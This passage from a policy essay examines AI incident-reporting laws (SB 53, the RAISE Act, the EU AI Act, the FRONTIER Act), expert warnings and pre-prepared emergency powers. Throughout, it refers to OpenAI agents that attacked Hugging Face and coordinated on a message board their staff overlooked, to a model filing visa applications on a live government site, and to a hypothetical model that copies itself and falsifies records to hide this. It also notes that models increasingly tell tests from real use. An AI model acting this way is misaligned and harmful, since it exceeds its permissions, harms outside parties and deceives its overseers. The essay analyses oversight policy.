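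Even so, a report to the state would have added nothing to what the public knew about the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day. A 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August. A broader definition of a reportable incident would have made more difference in the Australian case. OpenAI had recorded that intrusion by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to California officials, and SB 53 doesn't require them to tell the Australian government.

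### The attempts to amend it

On 21 August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes this as a reversal, saying OpenAI had once fought the law. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued for harmonising state rules with federal ones and did not name SB 53. OpenAI's leaders did oppose SB 1047.

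The most important fault in July was that OpenAI took so long to realise what its agents had done, and compulsory monitoring would help with that. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident requires a threat to a third party, so it would exclude a model that deceived only OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI left out this case even though it also asked for better safeguards against models that get round internal controls.

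Newsom went further on 18 September, ordering state agencies to recommend ways of making "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The proposals in their November report include making more incidents reportable, setting a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Licensed outside auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, so the state would depend less on what companies choose to tell it.

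None of these changes had become law by the end of November. The legislature's 2026 session had ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request, and members could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom had draft legislation ready and wanted it passed before he left office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

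### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Illinois's law is SB 315, and New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
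|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Closely follows California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
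| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | No general duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

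In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with a broader reporting trigger that, like SB 1047's, included autonomous behaviour no user had requested. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to California's law. Both states had considered language that fits the agent intrusions fairly well, and dropped it before the intrusions happened.

The European duty seems to have worked better at getting a report to officials in July. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI. The voluntary code lists cyberattacks among the serious security breaches that companies have five days to report. But GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after a report. METR and Redwood Research provided the independent account of how the agents behaved,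 at OpenAI's invitation.

The US federal government has asked developers to report incidents but has not passed a law requiring them to. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's new AI task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Federal agencies published guidance soon afterwards, but it was voluntary. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Congress could make reporting mandatory by passing a bill such as the FRONTIER Act. If the federal rule were as strict as SB 53's, SB 53 would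 let the OES accept reports made under the federal rule instead.

### Telling officials without telling the public

Incident reports, employees' reports and the summaries about internal use under SB 53 are all exempt from California's public records law. The legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly report containing only anonymised and aggregated information. An incident in January might not appear in it until the following January.

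Such a law only partly helps people who are counting on a warning shot. It raises *K*, the chance that an event becomes known, but only a few officials learn of the event, so voters and perhaps most legislators can't react to it.

One view is that it is enough to inform officials. They can ask technical questions that most newspaper readers couldn't, and companies will tell them more in confidence, as pilots tell NASA more than they would tell a reporter. Ziosi describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence for future policy, which doesn't require anyone to be frightened. Officials also sometimes act without a public outcry, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it cut off access to Anthropic's best models, though the public had seen no accident.

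The opposite view is that officials who learn of a danger privately can ignore it with few consequences for themselves. The nuclear regulator knew about the valve at Davis-Besse, and the aviation regulator had TWA's warning for four years before the crash. In California, the August hearing, Newsom's order and the attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI all followed public disclosure. Nobody can know whether a confidential report would have had the same effect, but legislators can't hold a hearing about an incident they don't know about. The OES may pass a report to legislators but doesn't have to, and it must first strongly consider trade secrets and security.

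Confidential reporting also gives specialists, by law, the head start over critics that Birkland's definition of a focusing event rules out.

The sceptics have the better case as long as the OES can do little with what it learns. It can review and forward a report, but California has no power to order an immediate shutdown. If the state gained that power, a confidential report might be enough to deal with one dangerous model. But most versions of the warning-shot strategy need a new law, and a confidential report still wouldn't lead a legislature to pass one.

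### What a public notice would have to include

A law could serve both purposes by requiring a full confidential report for the agency and a short notice for everyone else. California already collects most of the information for the notice. Its form asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The OES could publish those answers with the company's name. To be useful, the notice would also need to include the date the company discovered the incident, whether the incident affected anyone outside the company, whether the company informed them, and whether it had stopped the behaviour.

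The notice could leave out how the model broke in and how the company had trained it. If even a short description would help attackers, the agency could delay the notice until somebody had repaired the flaw, up to a fixed limit. The company shouldn't control the delay, because it has other reasons to want one. This kind of requirement has a precedent in California, which already makes hacked companies disclose data breaches, according to KQED.

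The real cost is that publicity makes concealment more attractive. Let *R* be what reporting an incident costs the company, *q* the chance that a concealed incident comes to light, and *C* what the company then loses, including the fine. A company that cares only about money will report if

$$R < q\,C$$

Suppose a confidential report costs a developer $2 million in legal work and staff time, and *q*, the chance that a concealed event is discovered, is 0.10, the illustrative value used earlier for events with no outside victim. Reporting is then worthwhile only if being caught would cost more than $20 million. If a public notice raises *R*, the cost of reporting, to $50 million through lost business, that threshold rises to $500 million, and California's $1 million fine is a trivial part of that amount.

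A law that makes incidents public therefore needs much larger penalties or a better chance of catching companies that hide them. Auditors with access to internal records and employees who can report safely would both raise that chance, *q*. If *q* were 0.5, being caught would need to cost a company only $100 million. The EU's maximum fine would exceed that for any company with a worldwide turnover above about $3.3 billion.

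## Expert statements and scientific assessments in place of a disaster

A reporting law works only if something goes wrong and somebody notices, but experts who think AI is dangerous can warn the public at any time. That makes the first two links in the chain from the first section (an event in time, and public knowledge of it) close to certain. People still have to believe the experts, and a government has to adopt a policy. If adoption keeps its illustrative probability of 0.6, a warning needs to convince people only about 22% of the time to match the original chain's overall probability of 0.13.

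A short statement with many signatures is easy to read and quote, but it contains no evidence. A scientific assessment is a formal review in which many experts state what is known about a risk and how certain they are. It contains plenty of evidence, but few politicians read all of it. An insider who speaks out may know things that no outside panel does, though a single person is easier to dismiss than a large group.

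### Signatures

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known statement on AI, a sentence that ranks the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later, the British government announced the summit it would hold at Bletchley Park, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement came out, so he may already have been planning something. The clearest sign of the statement's influence is a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament, in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it and called for an expert body on AI like the United Nations' climate panel. The statement reached its intended audience and probably helped bring about the scientific report that the summit commissioned, but no law can be confidently traced to it.

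The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter of March 2023, published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The three company heads who had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 did not sign this one.

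The closest legislative result is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed eleven months after the statement. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes their ban as permanent, whereas the statement set conditions for lifting one. Sanders cited a poll to defend the idea, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The statement may have made a ban easier to propose, but the connection between the two is weak.

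The Pacing the Frontier letter followed in July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, may have taken its title from the letter, but it gave other reasons for slowing down, including the attack. The commitments that followed were voluntary. Because the letter and the attack came so close together, nobody can say what the letter would have achieved alone.

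### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the writers had the final say over the text. The report describes evidence and does not recommend policies.

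Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the range of opinion instead of averaging it. On loss of control, the first edition (January 2025) recorded that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but it allows ministers to choose the opinion that suits their budget. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its terms more strictly, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. AI experts would have to agree on a probability before they could use such terms for loss of control.

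The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that AI is improving quickly but unevenly. Leading models had reached gold-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad problems but still failed at some simple tasks. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control, but that those abilities were growing. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", because rules made early may be the wrong ones and conclusive evidence may arrive too late.

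The report has had little effect on policy. The New Delhi summit that received it ended with a non-binding declaration, and Time reported that the United States declined to back the new edition. The report also became outdated quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after publication, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three months after that. Bengio's team had tried to keep the assessment current by publishing two shorter updates between the first and second editions.

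A less famous assessment had more effect on legislation. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how California should regulate frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to include their ideas, and Newsom signed it that September. This is the best example of an expert assessment leading to an AI law without anyone being hurt first. But Newsom had asked for the advice, and a legislator was ready to use it. The Hugging Face attack also did not trigger the resulting law's reporting requirement.

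A bipartisan US Senate working group also heard from experts, and in 2024 it recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards. Scripps News reports that Congress has done little to follow up.

### What the climate panel achieved

Climate change is the longest test of whether scientific assessments can make governments act. Two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and several hundred scientists from 25 countries contributed to its first scientific report in 1990. They were certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases. They calculated with confidence that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require cutting emissions from human activity by more than 60% immediately. They did not claim to have detected the human contribution to warming, and thought unequivocal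 detection was probably a decade or more away.

Governments responded before that detection. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations in December 1990, and negotiators adopted the text of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change 17 months later, in May 1992. This was fast for a treaty on a danger that had no clear victims yet. More than 150 countries signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June.

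However, other events helped the assessment. In June 1988, during a severe American drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not natural variation, and his testimony made front pages. The drought gave people a reason to listen, although it proved nothing about the long-term trend. The 1987 ozone treaty also gave diplomats a recent success to copy.

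The convention set no binding limit on emissions. It asked industrial countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, wording that the United States had insisted on weakening. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. Months before negotiators finished the protocol, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. By 2023, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% above their 1990 level, although the IPCC had published five more assessments, each with firmer conclusions than the last.

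Chernobyl led to two treaties that required little of their members and none that restricted reactors. Scientific assessments have had much the same kind of result, so their weak record does not show that a disaster would have worked better. Expert authority, like a shock, seems able to get governments to sign agreements that ask little of them. The ozone treaty went further largely because substitutes for CFCs existed or were within reach. In climate policy, governments believed the scientists, or at least signed a treaty that said so, but still would not pay to cut emissions, and more convincing experts would not have changed that.

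### Telling people that experts agree

Psychologists have tested a simpler version of the same idea. They show some people a short message, typically that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it. The usual measure of the effect is

$$d=\frac{\text{average with the message}-\text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

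*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments that told people about the scientific consensus on climate change, genetically modified food or vaccination. *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested the climate message on 10,527 people.

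| What the message changed | 43 experiments combined | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in what the scientists say | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | Not part of the analysis | 0.05, too small to rule out chance |
| Support for public action | Not part of the analysis | No direct effect found |

With an effect of 0.55, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 71% of those who saw no message. With an effect of 0.12, the figure is about 55%, and with no effect it would be 50%. People learn from the messages that scientists agree, but their own beliefs change only slightly and their policy preferences stay about the same.

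Also telling people that 88% of climate scientists call the situation a crisis made no further difference. The messages worked better on people who hadn't heard them before and on those who had most underestimated the consensus, including people on the political right. This is evidence against the common worry that such messages backfire on sceptics.

Some researchers argue that learning about the consensus increases support for action slowly and indirectly, by raising belief and worry first. That may happen, but the effects on belief and worry are so small that the effect on support would be even smaller. The experiments also measure only the effect of reading a sentence or two once in an online survey, so they can't show what ten years of repetition would do or how a senator writing a bill would respond.

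Persuading the public to worry about AI may be the wrong goal, because most American voters were already worried before the intrusions. These experiments didn't test whether expert statements can make a subject seem more urgent or influence officials.

### A researcher resigns

Officials reacted quickly to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included members who rarely say much about AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning".

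Coxon gave up Anthropic stock options by leaving two months before they would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, while stressing that current models pose relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that worry tends to increase with seniority.

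But Coxon disclosed no hidden incident, and he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was concerned about the effects of competition. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." David Sacks asked what Coxon had brought forward. *Follow the Power*, a partisan essay by amuseonx that takes Sacks's side, argues that he had brought a forecast, which journalists treated as a disclosure. The essay also points out that some of the first people to share the thread worked for advocacy groups whose funder had been an early investor in Anthropic, but it concedes that no document shows the funder directing a post.

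The criticism is fair but incomplete. Coxon's testimony was more like signing a public statement than leaking a memo. A forecast from someone who trained these models for three years is still evidence of what insiders believe, though readers of the 2023 statement already knew some of that.

The link to legislation is weaker than some accounts suggest. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that sources had told the news site Semafor that a bipartisan Senate bill was "motivated largely by" the resignation. The Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), does not make that claim. It reported that some lawmakers had been "jolted awake", and described the bill, by Cruz, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, as already in the works. Klobuchar had said on 30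 July that she and Thune would advance it straight after the August recess, as Whitford (2026) reported at the time. Thune told Reuters that month that he had been working on it "for quite a while". The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* gives a safer account, that the accusations put pressure on senators who were already writing a bill.

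The pressure did not last. On 10 September, Gold's sources thought the senators might introduce the bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. By the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In November, he told WFTV that he hoped for common ground in the next Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

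The bill, as Cruz described it, also did not address Coxon's warning. Coxon feared AI systems that improve themselves until nobody can control them, while Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Ted Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for the AI Kill Switch Act, which he had introduced in July. Lawmakers used the resignation to argue for what they already wanted, much as they do with disasters.

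Coxon himself thought that events still mattered. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements on pace between American developers more feasible. Such incidents probably also enlarged his own audience, since a researcher who resigned with the same message in 2024 would have had no escaped agents to point to.

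### What experts can't agree on, and who pays them

AI researchers have no consensus on extinction risk comparable to the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are warming the planet. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This disagreement lets politicians who want to do nothing cite distinguished computer scientists who think the danger is imaginary.

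A government can have reason to act even if experts disagree about the probability. If half the experts think the risk is 10% and the other half think it is zero, and an official can't tell which half is right, the sensible estimate is 5%. Few governments would license a reactor at that level of risk. The researchers in the survey also broadly agreed that work on reducing the risks deserved higher priority. An assessment can report this narrower agreement, but it isn't very newsworthy and doesn't show which restrictions would do more good than harm.

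Motives are a more awkward problem, because the companies that warn about AI also sell it and want a say in the rules. When OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory safety requirements, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a dangerous model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge, bar other federal agencies from suspending one, and override some state laws. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found these terms unacceptable from a company that had warned so loudly. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft was a starting point, that federal law should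 override state law only narrowly, and that the company would revise that part.

Self-interest does not always lead companies to seek weaker rules. In October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate bill on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted a stricter bill that required developers to disclose risks publicly, but also looser enforcement, objecting to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

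A warning is usually more believable if it would cost the speaker money. President Trump found such warnings suspicious and treated the cost as a reason to ignore them, asking who had ever seen the leaders of an industry call for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The practical answer is to discount what companies say about the details of a law and give more weight to people with less at stake. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI, and Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university. Like everyone, they have reputations to protect and causes to promote, but neither has a product that depends on the rules.

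Outside experts' dependence on company data is harder to fix. Climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide without the oil industry's permission, and a station on Mauna Loa in Hawaii has recorded it since 1958. Exxon's scientists privately made accurate forecasts of warming from the late 1970s, and the IPCC reached similar conclusions despite the company's silence. AI has no comparable independent source of data. Bengio's writers can read published papers and test released models, but they can't observe a model that a developer uses only internally. Even METR and Redwood Research, working on OpenAI's premises, could not review the incidents that OpenAI had excluded.

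Outsiders can run their own tests, as Britain's institute did with Mythos, and their assessments can at least list what they asked for and didn't get. Governments can also use the law instead of relying on goodwill. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. California's SB 813 requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. LaCasse gives the deadline as 1 January 2028, but Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control before then, by the end of 2027.

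## Policies prepared before the event

Officials who accept a warning still need a policy to adopt, and most policy windows close before anyone can write a good law from scratch. People who expect a warning shot have therefore started preparing measures. Some are drafts that legislators or governments would have to approve after the event. Others would already be in force when it happened, and could work even if the public never heard about it.

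### What people prepare

Drafting a law early allows time to settle difficult questions, such as which companies it covers and who can punish them. Draft treaties do the same for diplomats. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one for a worldwide halt. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. A draft can't make governments want a treaty, however. The IAEA's guidelines helped governments finish the 1986 notification treaty in five months, but those governments already wanted one.

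Emergency powers let an official impose a temporary measure after making a finding specified by law. Officials who lack suitable powers use whatever they have, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to using old powers of doubtful legality on frontier AI without due process for the affected company. It wants Congress to fix this by statute.

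An investigation body works out why an accident happened. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for plane crashes and can compel witnesses and companies to give it evidence. In 2022 the United States created a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which produced a thorough report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. But the board had no power to compel evidence and existed only by executive order. The government dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating break-ins at telephone companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, blames the lack of a statute for the board's short life. It adds that a public database lists roughly 1,600 AI incidents, and that apparently none has been investigated by anyone with the authority to demand more information.

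In a crisis exercise, officials act out an emergency to find out who would do what. The US cybersecurity agency held one on AI with companies in June 2024, and seven months later it published a guide to sharing information about AI incidents. Exercises can reveal problems that nobody then fixes. In 2019, the US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise simulated a flu pandemic that began in China, and agencies were unsure which of them was in charge. They were confused again when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

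An if-then commitment specifies in advance a measure and the condition that triggers it. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must not release it until users can't get that help. People who disagree about the danger can agree on such a rule because a sceptic thinks the measure will probably never be required. If the measure would cost $10 billion and a sceptic sees a 1% chance of the condition being met, the expected cost by their estimate is $100 million. Both sides still have to agree on a test for whether the condition has been met.

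### Paying for the option to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how strictly. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best rules. They also assume that some regulation will eventually be necessary and that competent institutions take a long time to build. A government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will therefore probably be too late to respond proportionately.

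Winter and Bullock's list includes reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models before release, and channels for sharing information with allies. They also want voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft, and legal definitions that regulators can update without a new statute. They say these measures would put negligible burdens on companies and that the cost would fall mainly on taxpayers.

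That is a little optimistic. Their list allows for mandatory testing, and a company in a close race would not consider a few weeks' delay negligible. A later government could also misuse the capacity. Let *k* be the cost of building it, *p* the chance that it is needed, and *Δ* the harm avoided by acting quickly instead of starting from nothing. Let *m* be the chance of misuse and *H* the resulting harm. Building the capacity is worthwhile if

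$$k+mH<p\,\Delta$$

Suppose *k* is $5 billion, *p* is 5% and *Δ* is $200 billion. The right-hand side is then $10 billion, twice the budget cost. But a 10% chance of misuse that does $60 billion of harm adds $6 billion to the left-hand side, and the investment is no longer worthwhile. These invented numbers illustrate why limits on the new powers matter as much as the budget does.

### The FRONTIER Act's reports and audits

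The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the most detailed American attempt to combine several of these preparations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers more duties as they get larger, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
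| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; summarise the risks of internal use for the government every three months |
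| Very large | Over three years, has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

Developers must report incidents similar to those in SB 53, except that a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts even if nobody is hurt. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and must tell the police within 24 hours of discovering one that puts lives in imminent danger. Each day's delay can cost the developer up to $1 million.

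The yearly auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own safety framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough, including for models the company only uses internally. It reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company can't hold back a bad report. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a very large risk.

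### An order that could stop internal use

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. To do this, the Secretary would have to find that one of these activities presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but could overrule the Under Secretary. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does.

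The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm. A risk may therefore count as imminent even if the harm itself is not close. A Secretary could argue that a deceptive model with dangerous abilities qualifies as soon as it exists. This reading would make the power useful before a disaster, but also easy to abuse.

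A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding. Courts can review final orders, but they can't block a provisional one unless the company brings a constitutional claim. A violation can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful one can carry up to ten years in prison.

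This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still claim to be acting on other grounds.

### Tracing an event that only the developer has seen

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to another of its developer's computers and alters records to hide this from the staff. Nobody outside the company is affected. Under the bill as introduced, the following would happen:

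1. An employee or a monitoring system has to notice. If managers ignore an employee's concerns, the employee can report them to the government, but the bill contains no protection against being fired.
2. The company decides whether the event counts. If it does, the company has 72 hours to report it.
3. The Under Secretary receives the report in confidence and must review it. The report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, unless regulations require more. State attorneys general can opt in to receive such reports.
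4. If the developer is very large, the Under Secretary can order a special assessment by a verifier.
5. A verifier who concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.
6. The Secretary may suspend the model but doesn't have to.
7. Congressional committees get a copy of any order within three days. The public learns of it if the Secretary makes it final, which could happen between about 10 and 45 days after the provisional order.

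*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that only about five companies are large enough to need a verifier, so officials have no duty to pass on a report from a smaller one. The post also objects that the government gets no power to investigate. That is true for smaller developers, but the objection overlooks special assessments, in which verifiers can demand records and interview staff. The government can then ask for the verifier's unredacted report and supporting material.

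Step 2 is the weakest because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The Canary Institute's post applies the term to any model that breaks out of its test environment. A company's lawyers could reply that control was never lost because staff could switch the model off throughout.

In OpenAI's case, if the 72 hours had started with the alert of 27 June 2026 or the security incident opened on 5 July, Commerce would have received a report by 30 June or 8 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the people who saw the agents' message board didn't understand its importance, and an official reading a short report might not have either. The kill-switch bill probably wouldn't have applied to the attack. It excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

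### A law takes time to start working

If the FRONTIER Act were passed during a crisis, some of it would not be ready in time to help. The Under Secretary would have 180 days both to open a reporting channel and to write the rules for licensing verifiers. The largest companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so the duty to refer a dangerous model to the Secretary might not apply to anyone for 18 months or more. The Secretary's emergency power, the strongest in the bill, has no starting date and would presumably be available at once, before most of the people meant to inform its use were in place. The bill also provides no money for the new office, according to the Canary Institute's post.

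The bill also sets no starting date for its limits on state law. It would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those states might therefore lose the power to demand incident reports, months before the federal government could receive any.

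Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the bill's June draft would have gone further, with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. Over the next seven weeks, the sponsors improved the draft by cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and closing a loophole for companies that spend heavily but earn nothing, though they also dropped its whistleblower protections. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

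Then progress slowed. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee vote on the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and, Saxena reported, a full House vote in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. It had still not reached a vote, although its text was ready when the Hugging Face attack became public.

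Trahan's reworked version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's account, it would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The disclosure and audits would cover a sudden acceleration of research inside a developer, which staff might never report as an incident. Trahan released an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text a week later.

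### Who has to be alarmed, and when

| Preparation | What sets it off | Who must be alarmed at that point? | Can it respond to an event only the developer has seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft law or treaty | A vote or an agreement between governments | Legislators or governments, and often voters | Only after adoption |
| Emergency power | An official's finding | The official | Yes, if somebody informs the official |
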